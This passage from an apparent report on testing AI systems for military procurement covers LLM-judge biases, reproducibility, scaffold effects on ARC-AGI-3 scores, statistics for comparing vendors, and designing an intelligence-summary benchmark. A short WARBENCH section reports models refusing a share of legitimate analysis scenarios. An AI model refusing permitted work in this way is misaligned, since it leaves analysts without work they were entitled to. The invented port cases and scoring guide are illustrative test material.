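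In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini marked human-written answers well enough to stand in for a reviewer. Compared with the expert who had created the tasks, it passed on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because a harness mostly marks AI-written answers. Testers who validate a judge on old staff reports might overestimate how well it will mark a model's reports.

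The Thai study found a different weakness. Its 26 judges overwhelmingly interpreted the marking guide as most of the examiners did, and none reproduced the minority examiner's interpretation. Larger and more expensive models did no better. If an agency chose its judge by agreement with most of its analysts, it would build the majority view into the test, and a system that reasoned like a dissenting analyst could lose marks for it.

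Judges also have biases unrelated to the quality of an answer:

- **Position.** When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the result. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, favoured one position about 69 percent of the time in Norman and colleagues' test, where a fair judge would be at 50. It also gave nearly identical verdicts on repeat runs, so a tester who checked only for consistency would have rated it among the best. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the bias, and marking each answer separately avoids it.
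- **Own work.** Judges recognise and favour text they wrote themselves, according to earlier research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Later work linked this to how familiar the text seems to the judge, so the bias can extend to other companies' models. *SecRespond* found little sign of it with a detailed marking guide.
- **Length.** Older judges often preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such effect in any of the 21, though they tried only one set of marking instructions.

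A model's preference for its own work matters most in a vendor-agnostic harness, because a judge model from one bidder could favor that bidder's system. Inspect's standard model-grading function uses the model under test as its own judge unless the tester names another. For a procurement test, the government would need to override that default and use the same judge, or panel of judges, for every supplier.

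The invented item could use all three methods, with software checking the number, a judge marking the explanation, and a person re-marking a random sample of the judge's work. The re-marking should continue after launch, because a judge that agreed with experts on earlier models' answers may not agree with them on a new model's.

### Output and reporting

The reporting layer turns marks and logs into a summary for decision makers and a detailed record for testers. An officer choosing software for a maintenance depot may not care about item 14, but the line "In 21 of the 36 errors, the system chose a replaced part" describes a problem that the 82 percent score alone would not show and that the depot could fix, for example by updating the catalogue. A good summary also states how far the score is likely to be off by chance.

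A score can mislead if the report does not explain how to read it. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is a good score on a measure of toxic language and a poor one on a coding test. They also computed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for the open model Llama-2-7B. On the same text, the perplexity was 5.5 when they averaged the model's error over tokens and 8.8 when they averaged it over words. On MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, an older Llama model scored 63.7 in one harness and 48.8 in another.

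Many published results lack the details needed to explain such gaps. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats and found that, on average across the formats, only 27 percent of entries listed the service that ran the model and 23 percent listed the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. They propose a common record with five blocks: who ran the test, which model they ran and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and what they mean, and optionally every question and answer. Two of the paper's contributors work at Kitware, a JATIC contractor. If MYSTIC DEPOT adopted such a record, its results could be stored in the same database as those of other test programs.

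The detailed record should also include the version of the harness and the log of any model judge. If someone later finds a fault in the marking guide, testers can re-mark the stored answers instead of running every system again.

### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring repeats the process when a new model arrives or an old one changes. The software registers the model, runs the relevant benchmarks, compares the scores with earlier ones and alerts someone if they drop. In the invented example, the new version has stopped checking the manufacturer's notices. People might miss a drop of a point or two in the average score, but comparing the results item by item would show that the model lost marks only on questions about replaced parts.

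The Pentagon has reason to want this. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September 2026, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. He told reporters that users of Maven, the military's software for analysing battlefield data, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. These opinions are useful, but they don't show whether the new models make more or fewer mistakes on the same work.

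Suppliers also sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn. A harness that runs only when there is a new version number will miss these changes. Rerunning a fixed set of items every week or month would catch more of them.

The judge must stay the same during these comparisons. If the company behind the judge updates it, scores may fall even though the system under test has not changed. Testers can guard against this by keeping an open model as a fixed judge, or by having the new judge re-mark a batch of old answers before they switch to it. Frequent reruns take computing time and also increase the risk of contamination, because each run on a hosted model shows the test items to the supplier again.

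### What existing open harnesses provide

A bidder could build on existing software. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with the company Meridian Labs, has the widest range of features. It connects to more than 20 model suppliers, can run open models locally, and includes over 200 ready-made evaluations. It can also test outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI in a sandbox, and its log viewer lets a tester follow an agent's actions step by step.

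The harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, runs standard sets of questions, particularly on open models, which would suit the open-model baselines that DIU wants. For many multiple-choice tests, it reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable option as the answer. This method is fast and precise, but most of the suppliers in Norman and colleagues' study did not reveal those probabilities, so a test that depends on them cannot treat every vendor alike.

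HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) reports several measures side by side, such as accuracy and robustness, and publishes item-level results. Batzner and colleagues were therefore able to compare those results with their own reruns of three models on 14 HELM tests. On one test, the same HELM recipe had selected different examples because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. A government harness should therefore store the exact items it used as well as the instructions for fetching them.

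| Requested feature | Inspect | EleutherAI's harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to rival models | Over 20 suppliers, plus local models | Hosted and local models; some tests need answer probabilities | Hosted and local models |
| Agents in a sandbox | Yes | Designed for questions with text answers | Designed for questions with text answers |
| Results | Log viewer for testers | Score tables and item-level files | Public leaderboards and item-level records |
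| Automatic testing of each new model | Batch runs; scheduling needs extra software | Needs extra software | Needs extra software |
| Simulated network failure | Needs extra software | Needs extra software | Needs extra software |
| Measures of human-AI teams | Needs extra software and a study design | Needs extra software and a study design | Needs extra software and a study design |

The biggest gaps are in what DIU wants for military use: tests under poor communications, tests of people working with AI, and reports that a commander can act on. Automated attacks are a partial exception, since testers can already run sets of hostile prompts as ordinary benchmarks. A company could build the missing parts on top of Inspect, whose documentation describes ways to add new model connections, sandboxes and scorers. It would then spend more of the prototype money on the military features and less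 on rebuilding connectors. The government could also inspect the core scoring code, whatever the contract said about the rest.

Federal guidance on running such tests was still in draft when companies bid. NIST accepted comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026, a week after DIU's deadline. The International Network's guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, followed in July.

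### Running a harness on classified networks

On an ordinary computer, Inspect installs with one command from a public software repository, and many of its evaluations download their data from Hugging Face. Neither works on an air-gapped network, so staff have to gather the harness, every library it depends on, the sandbox images, the test data and the model weights on a connected machine. They scan the files for malware and carry them across on approved media or send them through a one-way link. After the transfer, they compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original's to check that nothing changed on the way.

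They repeat this for every update, so the models and tests inside will tend to lag behind those outside. For a closed model, the supplier must also agree to place its weights on the government's network. Classified cloud services make this easier, because the supplier can install and maintain the model in an approved data centre. Vincent reports that the Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models on classified systems, though suppliers and deployment methods vary between workspaces.

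The judge also has to run inside the air gap, which is a handicap because downloadable judges scored lower than the best closed model in Norman and colleagues' study. On JudgeBench, the best closed model had a kappa of 0.88. The best downloadable judge, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 0.72, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reached 0.69, and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B reached only 0.29. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which two small local judges gave highly repeatable marks that bore little relation to those of a human panel. In another, a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human marks better than one large judge. An air-gapped site could try such a panel, but it should still plan for more human marking than an unclassified site.

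Evaluators need to handle results at the right classification level. The logs of a top secret test contain the test's documents and the model's answers about them, so they are top secret too. A score can be sensitive even by itself. An enemy who learned that an AI system misses a certain kind of vehicle 40 percent of the time would know which vehicle to use. US rules allow officials to classify the weaknesses of military systems, as well as collections of unclassified facts that together reveal something the separate facts don't.

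The harness should label each record with its classification and keep summaries separate from logs. Moving unclassified results up to a secret or top secret network is fairly simple, but moving anything down requires a review, usually by a person. A complete comparison of models across all three levels could therefore exist only on the top secret network, where many of the people buying AI for unclassified work could not see it.

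Scores from the public version of a model may not hold for the copy inside, even if the two share a name. To fit a model onto the available hardware, engineers often quantise it, storing its weights with less numerical precision. They may also shorten the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The inside copy may be an older version, have different safeguards or lack the web search that helped the public version. The International Network considers such degraded performance a particular risk when testers host a model themselves, and advises them to compare a small set of results with the developer's published scores.

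An air-gapped site can check more closely by running the same unclassified items on both copies and comparing the answers one by one. In the invented parts test, for example, a shorter context on the classified copy might cut off the manufacturer's notice at the end of a long search result. The classified copy would then order F-1193, while the hosted model would order F-2207.

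## Reproducible scores and fair comparison between vendors

DIU asked for assessment that is "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic", according to DefenseScoop. A reproducible test should give the same score when a tester repeats it and when another team runs it on its own computers. For the test to be vendor-agnostic, any difference between two systems' scores should come from the systems themselves rather than from how the testers set them up.

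A harness can meet the first two demands and fail the third. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on a set of puzzle games with the official test software, and 38.3 percent after two changes to the settings. Another team using the official software would probably have got close to 13.3 percent, but that reproducible score was a poor guide to how the model performs in OpenAI's own products.

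A contract would need to define "reproducible", because people use the word loosely. Von Laszewski and colleagues take it to mean stable results across versions, seeds (the numbers that start a random process) or environments. Showing stability across environments, especially between open and air-gapped networks, is much harder than showing it across seeds, which is fairly easy on one machine.

### Why one model gets different scores

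Part of the variation is chance. A language model usually draws each next token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so it can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, shows that the amount of chance differs between tests with the same average score. A group of models scored about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered the same table problem more consistently across runs than the same logic problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to another. To get a steadier score, a tester should therefore add questions to the table test and repeat runs of the logic test.

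Testers can turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose its most probable token. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary, partly because suppliers process many users' requests in batches. The batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which can change the total slightly because computers round after each step. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Such a small difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long answer has many of these near-ties, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. The effect is larger for agents, because a different first search can lead to a different file and a different conclusion.

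Different hardware can change the rounding in the same way. On an air-gapped machine, the government can fix the chip, the software and the batch size, and should be able to repeat a run of an open model almost exactly. It can't do this with a model on a supplier's servers, so a realistic contract would require scores to agree within a stated margin. Supercomputer tests have a related problem. Von Laszewski and colleagues explain that administrators often give the benchmark exclusive use of the machine, and that agencies use the results to decide what to buy, although the eventual users will share the machine.

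The wording of the instructions also affects scores. It was one cause of the 15-point gap between two harnesses' MMLU scores for an older Llama model, along with differences in how the harnesses read its answers. As a precaution, evaluators can write several versions of the instructions, run them all and report the spread. A system that gains five points from one phrase will probably lose them when ordinary staff type their own requests.

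An unannounced model update, or a change in how the supplier runs the model, can look like any of these effects. According to the International Network, different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Running a fixed open model beside the hosted one helps testers locate the cause. If both scores fall in the same week, the fault is probably in the harness or the judge. If only the hosted model's score falls, the testers should ask the supplier what changed.

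### ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold and the budget have the largest measured effects on scores, and ARC-AGI-3 shows both. The benchmark consists of simple grid games with no instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then finish each level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models on efficiency by comparing the number of actions they take with the number human testers needed.

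In the run that produced GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3 percent, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that kept the reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test on the public games, with a slightly different length limit.

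ARC Prize then began to publish two scores. Its Standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter set-up lets a model use the memory features its supplier built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a newer model's results on both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort (how much reasoning the model does before it acts). ARC Prize kept the games used for these results semi-private.

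| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the Standard set-up but less than one with the adapter. The effect of reasoning effort on this model therefore can't be reported without naming the scaffold. The maximum setting also cost the least in both set-ups, presumably because the model wastes fewer moves when it thinks longer.

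The headline figure of 99.9 percent is the best of six adapter runs, and the other five range from 96.7 to 98.6. Some of that spread may be luck, and choosing the best run afterwards favors lucky ones. The inflation is small here but would matter in a close competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI used the 99.9 percent to declare an era of artificial general intelligence, although ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day.

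The pattern continued with the next generation of models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the Standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking at 81.2 percent. A buyer who looked only at Standard scores would pick Fable and see Gemini as far behind Astra, even though Gemini and Astra are almost level with adapters.

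Neither ranking is wrong. Adapter scores are now too close to 100 percent to separate good systems. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best adapter score rose by 0.1 points, while the Standard score rose by 7.6 points. The Standard set-up still separates good systems, but its scores partly measure how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning. That would matter to an agency planning to connect a bare model to simple software of its own, but much less to one buying a finished product with the supplier's memory features built in.

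Those features might not be available on a classified network. OpenAI's settings rely on its Responses API, a service that can carry reasoning from one request to the next. On an air-gapped network, the supplier would have to install an equivalent service along with the model. Otherwise, the Standard score might better predict performance there, even for a customer who had bought the full product elsewhere. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so an auditor would have an incomplete record of why an agent acted as it did.

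A model's effort setting can decide a close ranking on other tests too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at maximum effort, but at the next setting down it tied with its rivals at 62.

### When a gap is more than chance

Scaffolds can move a score by 30 points or more, but many procurement decisions will turn on gaps of three or four. For those, the first thing to check is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a system gets a share p of n tasks right, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

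SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose two systems take the same 400 tasks. System A gets 312 right (78 percent) and system B gets 296 (74 percent). The formula gives A a standard error of 2.1 points and B one of 2.2. If each system had taken a separate sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 3.0 points. The usual rule of thumb is that a gap should be about twice its standard error, or 6 points here, before testers rule out luck, so A's 4-point lead would fall well short.

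But A and B took the same tasks, and the harness has a record of each one. Both systems solved 272 tasks and both failed 64. A alone solved 40, and B alone solved 24. A paired comparison gives each task a difference of +1, −1 or 0 and takes the standard error of the average difference:

SE = √(((40 + 24)/400 − ((40 − 24)/400)²) / 400) ≈ 2.0 points.

The calculation for separate samples allows for the possibility that A drew easier tasks. Here both systems ran the same tasks, so pairing removes this source of error. The benefit is large when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and small when their failures are unrelated. Pairing requires each system's result on every task, not just its average.

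A's lead is now twice its standard error but is still borderline. If the systems were equally good, each of the 64 tasks that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 would occur about 6 percent of the time. An officer could reasonably treat A as probably the better system and still choose between the two on a modest difference in price.

Repeated runs reduce the error by less than people expect. Suppose the testers run A five times on each task. They have 2,000 results, and the basic formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points. That is too small, because there are still only 400 different tasks. The correct calculation separates two kinds of variation. One, V_b, is the variation between tasks in the system's chance of success. The other, V_w, is the variation between attempts at the same task. With k attempts per task,

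SE = √((V_b + V_w/k) / n).

If V_b were 0.112 and V_w were 0.060, A's standard error would be 2.1 points with one run and 1.8 with five, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.7. After the first few repeats, money is better spent on writing new tasks, though for classified work that takes cleared experts' time.

The right formula also depends on what the score is for. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. A tester checking whether an update has damaged a system can use benchmark accuracy. Because the questions are then fixed, V_b drops out of the formula, and five runs would cut A's standard error to 0.5 points. A depot that wants to know how a system will handle next year's faults needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin. NIST found that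 two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A supplier could quote the margin for benchmark accuracy to a customer who assumes it applies to generalized accuracy.

NIST also tried a more complex method, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. Like the item response formula that CAISI used on DeepSeek, it estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST says testers can check some of those assumptions, and that doing so may also reveal faults in the benchmark.

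Clustered tasks increase the standard error. Suppose the 400 tasks came from 40 intelligence reports, with ten questions on each. A system that misreads one report may fail several of its questions, so the ten results are not independent. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the variance rises 2.8 times. The 400 tasks then carry as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the paired standard error rises from 2.0 points to 3.3. Chance could again easily explain A's lead. Drawing two questions from each of 200 reports would be much better than drawing ten from each of 40, if the agency could find enough reports.

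Testers should use a calculation like this to set the number of tasks before the test, as the International Network recommends. With the same level of agreement between systems, testers would need about 780 independent tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 4-point gap. More bidders also mean more false alarms. Ten equally good systems make 45 pairs, and about two would appear to differ at the usual 5 percent threshold.

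None of this corrects for a poor set-up. If the software discards a model's reasoning, running more tasks will only measure an artificially low score more precisely.

### What "vendor-agnostic" can mean

The “no systemic advantage” condition that Peck quotes could mean that every system gets identical instructions, tools and limits. ARC Prize's Standard set-up follows this approach. Its strengths are that the rules are public, no supplier controls them, and a small company faces the same conditions as a large one.

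Testing every model through the same interface can still favour one vendor. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task, so software that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. Another company's model might depend less on keeping its reasoning. ARC Prize did not design the Standard interface to hurt any supplier, but DIU's wording also covers unintended advantages. In November, switching to an adapter raised Gemini's score by 48 points and Astra's by 30, which suggests that the common interface had lowered Gemini's score more. The comparison is not exact, because Astra reached the maximum score of 100 percent.

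Giving every model an equal budget raises the same difficulty. A token limit favours models that write tersely, and companies divide text into tokens differently. A time limit favours vendors with the fastest servers. GPT-6 Astra's runs with ARC Prize's adapter took little more than a quarter as long as its Standard runs, so a strict time limit would have widened the gap. A dollar limit favours a supplier that cuts its price to win the contract. The best choice is usually the limit that users will face, such as the ten minutes an analyst has before a briefing.

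Fairness can also mean letting each system do its best. The International Network argues that a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. It sensibly separates producing answers from marking them. The marking should always be identical, with the same criteria and judge. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on what the testers want to learn.

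Letting each supplier use its own set-up is unfair in a different way, because one may work much harder on it than another. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, or scaffold, and 30.16 percent without it. The Strands team described Opus 5 as a weaker model. If one bidder used a scaffold like that and another submitted a bare model, the scores would mostly measure their engineers' work. This may be acceptable when the scaffold is part of the purchase, but only if it helps on real work as well as on the test.

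The International Network advises evaluators to divide the tasks into separate sets so that tuning does not inflate the final score. It recommends inspecting a handful of tasks by hand, tuning on most of the rest, and keeping 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score until tuning is over. It also recommends recording every setting tried. For a procurement test, the government could also set the same limits on trial runs and engineering hours for all bidders.

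Classified tasks make equal tuning harder because a company with cleared engineers could practise on secret material that would be closed to a start-up without them. The government could reduce this advantage by keeping the classified tasks for the final run and giving every bidder an unclassified practice set with the same format and kinds of problem.

The most practical remedy is to report both scores, as ARC Prize now does. In the illustration, the common set-up gave A 78 percent and B 74. The report might add a second round:

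| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Common set-up | 78% | 74% |
| Supplier's own set-up | 81% | 87% |
| Cost per task, own set-up | $0.40 | $1.10 |
| Supplier's tuning work | 60 hours | 700 hours |

An office that already has its own software and needs only a model would lean towards A. An office that wants a complete product might choose B, if the extra accuracy is worth 70 cents a task. B's result took 700 hours of work, so it may not carry over to a different mission without a lot more, and A might catch up if its supplier put in the same effort.

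Two scores also let officials pick the one that favours the supplier they already prefer. They can guard against this by stating before the test which score will count and why. The International Network recommends a similar practice, preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods and draft the report's format before they start work on the model. An agency in a public dispute with one supplier, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, has particular reason to do this, since the loser will look for signs that the agency chose the rules afterwards.

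When the government knows how it will deploy the system, it is worth running a third set-up that uses the actual prompts, tools, hardware and limits of the intended office. This forecasts performance best, but the result applies only to that office, so it suits a final comparison of two or three candidates better than a first comparison of twenty.

### When the test supplier has a stake in the result

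If a company that sells AI models chose the harness's default settings, it would be choosing them for its competitors too. Even without cheating, it could give its own model an advantage. Its engineers know that model best, so its connector would probably work well from the first day, while a fault in a rival's connector might go unnoticed for months.

OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 shows why a supplier's knowledge is useful and why relying on it is a problem. Its engineers saw an implausibly low score for their own model, read the logs and found a real problem in the set-up. ARC Prize's later results with its adapter support their diagnosis. OpenAI says it had previously traced other surprisingly low public scores to the same cause. But it also advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests that use its recommended settings, including its own API. A company has much more reason to investigate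 its own low scores than its high ones or a competitor's low ones. If a supplier ran the harness, the remaining errors would therefore tend to favour it, even if every correction it made was right.

Unlike its competitors, a supplier could also see the tasks, which would help it train its next model, deliberately or otherwise. It could see rivals' complete answers and where they fail. Promises to keep the testing staff apart from the model developers reduce the risk, but an agency cannot easily check from outside that they are kept.

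Companies that do not sell models can also have a financial interest in the scores. A testing firm may earn most of its income from a few AI developers, or one of them may own part of it. In 2024 Scale AI began a pilot to evaluate language models for CDAO, and the following year it sold a 49 percent stake to Meta, which develops its own models. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, whose model achieved the 99.95 percent with Amazon's toolkit. Neither fact shows that a score is wrong, but an agency should know about such ties before it relies on a score, and ownership can change during a contract.

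Ordinary federal procurement rules limit when contractors can evaluate their own products. Since most of those rules do not apply to other transaction agreements, DIU would probably have to write its own restrictions into the contract. The strictest option would exclude anyone who sells models or depends on companies that do. This would be simple to explain, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about testing AI. A small independent company might also still rely on model developers for early access and discounted computing.

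A workable compromise would let such companies supply software but not control the comparison. Government staff would hold the secret tasks, choose the judge and approve the default settings. Each bidder could inspect its own connector and challenge the settings before the final run, and the government would keep the objections and its replies on file. Suppliers would have to declare their investors and largest customers, and a supplier with a model in the competition would hand that round to someone else. NIST, which sells no models and already runs companies' models on unpublished data, could do this for unclassified tests.

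The strongest check is for an independent team to rerun part of the comparison from the stored tasks, settings and code. If the team gets the same scores, they are reproducible. It should then change the supplier's defaults, such as the memory settings, and see whether the ranking changes. If a vendor's lead disappears under another reasonable set-up, it is a weak basis for a contract.

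## Building a benchmark for a military or intelligence task

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its creators say it measures. A test can be reproducible and fair to every vendor but still measure the wrong ability. Most steps in DIU's benchmark method, from requirements to maintenance, help establish or preserve construct validity.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in the benchmark's purpose, tasks, scoring or its creators' claims. They narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences with a keyword search, then screened them with a language model. 29 experts read the remaining papers and answered 21 questions about these areas for each one. The review stops at 2024 and omits tests that companies release without peer review.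 Its percentages are approximate because experts who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

In this invented, unclassified example of the steps, an intelligence office wants an AI assistant that summarises conflicting reports about activity at a port.

### From the mission to a list of tasks

Requirements elicitation means finding out what users need and which mistakes would hurt them. In the example, analysts tell the benchmark team that they read the summaries before a morning briefing to decide which ships to watch. They can tolerate a missing detail, but they once went after the wrong ship because a summary didn't show that its sources disagreed. The team writes a page or two naming the users, the permitted sources, the time limit and the most harmful errors.

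Teams often make the mistake of testing a broad ability such as "reasoning". Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. CSIS proposes testing defence AI like a junior staff officer, on how well it interprets a commander's intent and copes with ambiguity. These abilities are closer to the job, but "copes with ambiguity" still needs a definition clear enough for two markers to recognise it in an answer.

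Task decomposition does this by splitting the job into parts that testers can score. The port assistant has to:

- find the reports that bear on the question;
- extract the date of each event, which may differ from the date of the report;
- reconcile conflicts between reports;
- state how confident the reader should be.

Scoring each step of a task separately shows where a system fails. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested search and answering separately on questions about 415 public intelligence and policy reports. All 15 search systems listed the right report among their top ten results for at least 93 percent of questions. But even when given the right passages, the best of six open models gave flawed answers to 28 percent of factual questions, 47 percent of those needing an inference and 70 percent of those about risk. The last figure is rough because the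 sample probably contained only about ten risk questions.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which covers analysis of cryptocurrency markets, found a similar pattern. Leading models had more trouble with placing information in time, describing risk and reconciling sources than with single facts. Those difficulties closely match the last three parts of the port task.

The opposite mistake is to score only the parts. A system that gets each of the four parts right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated failures, would get all four right in only 66 percent of cases, so the port team should score complete summaries as well. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) criticises earlier tests of threat analysis for covering only fragments of the work, which it divides into triage, deep search and drafting. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes an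 evaluation of those three stages in which no model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack.

The survey also lists four requirements for verified intelligence: claims that readers can trace to a source, calibrated confidence, disclosure of any disagreements between sources, and review by an analyst. None of the papers it covers showed a system that met all four.

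### Designing the inputs

The product of this step is a set of cases, each with a question, some reports and notes on what a good answer must contain. In one port case, an analyst wants to know when the cargo ship *Orsa* left. The archive holds 40 reports, and four of them matter:

- The harbour log records that the *Orsa* left berth 6 at 22:00 on 3 May.
- A satellite image from noon on 4 May shows berth 6 empty and a similar ship at berth 2.
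- A newspaper of 6 May quotes a dockworker who saw the *Orsa* in port on 5 May.
- A website repeats the newspaper's story on 7 May.

A system that only counts sources would find two on each side, while a better one would detect that the website adds no independent evidence and that the dockworker may have seen the other ship.

Other cases need different correct answers, because a system could score well just by trusting officials if the official log were always right. In some cases, the evidence should be inconclusive. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on military maps and orders, includes missions that cannot succeed, to test whether a model recognises this when the question is misleading.

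Designers can also damage good inputs on purpose. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deleted between 20 and 80 percent of the sentences in descriptions of historical battles, and in other runs replaced facts with contradictory reports. Every model received the same damaged versions. The port team could copy this method but would have to revise the expected answers. For example, "probably left on 3 May" would no longer be justified without the harbour log.

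The most common error is to use whatever material is at hand. About 12 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used only such material, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. The review gives the example of reusing a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how it handles harder ones. A port team that drew only on finished intelligence reports would have a similar problem, because those reports mostly cover questions that analysts managed to answer. It would do better to list the main kinds of activity, source and conflict, then write cases for each combination.

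### A scoring guide and two scored answers

Scoring criteria turn the users' priorities into marks. A short guide for the *Orsa* case could look like this:

| Part | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reports | Uses all four relevant reports | Misses one | Misses two or more |
| Extracting dates | Every event date correct | One wrong | Two or more wrong |
| Reconciling conflicts | States the disagreement and notes that the website repeats the newspaper | States the disagreement only | Hides the disagreement |
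| Stating confidence | Fits the evidence and gives a reason | Fits the evidence but gives no reason | Missing, or does not fit the evidence |

Here are two invented answers:

**Answer A:** "The *Orsa* probably left on the evening of 3 May. The harbour log records its departure, and a satellite image from 4 May shows its berth empty. A newspaper and a website place it in port on 5 May."

**Answer B:** "The *Orsa* was still in port on 5 May. Two press reports confirm this, although the harbour log gives its departure as 3 May. Confidence: high."

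Answer A gets 2, 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 7 out of 8. It loses a point because it lists the website without noting that the story is a copy. Answer B gets 1, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 4. It misses the satellite image and is highly confident in a conclusion that is probably wrong.

Half marks seem too high for an answer that could send analysts after the wrong ship. The analysts named hidden disagreement as the most harmful error, and false certainty does similar damage, so the team could fail any answer that scores zero for conflicts or confidence. The guide should also cover refusals. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios. All three closed models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. A refusal leaves the analyst without a summary, so it should count as a failure, but the report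 should list it separately from wrong answers.

A system's confidence is calibrated if its conclusions prove right about as often as its wording implies, which no single case can show. ODNI's analytic standards have long defined "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If only 40 of 100 conclusions that the assistant called "likely" were true, it would be overconfident, even if each summary sounded sensible.

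The most common fault in scoring is measuring what is easy to mark. A program that counted the words an answer shares with a reference answer might rate answers A and B about the same. *CyberThreat-Eval* calls instead for measures based on what analysts need. For *WARBENCH*, three military law experts broke legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist, for example, compares the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians. Three language models then marked the answers against the checklists. All three were also among the nine models tested, which a procurement test should avoid.

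### Baselines from open models and from people

A score of 70 percent means little on its own. It is poor if a free model also scores 70 and impressive if trained analysts score 50. The team therefore runs reference systems on the finished cases and stores their scores with the benchmark, along with the settings and scaffold used.

The open models that DIU wants as baselines are easy to keep and rerun, and they show how much a vendor has added. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B-Base on US military doctrine and defence news. On the paper's multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25 percent, the model's score rose from 72 to 86 percent. A buyer who saw only the final score might credit all of it to the military training, which added 14 points.

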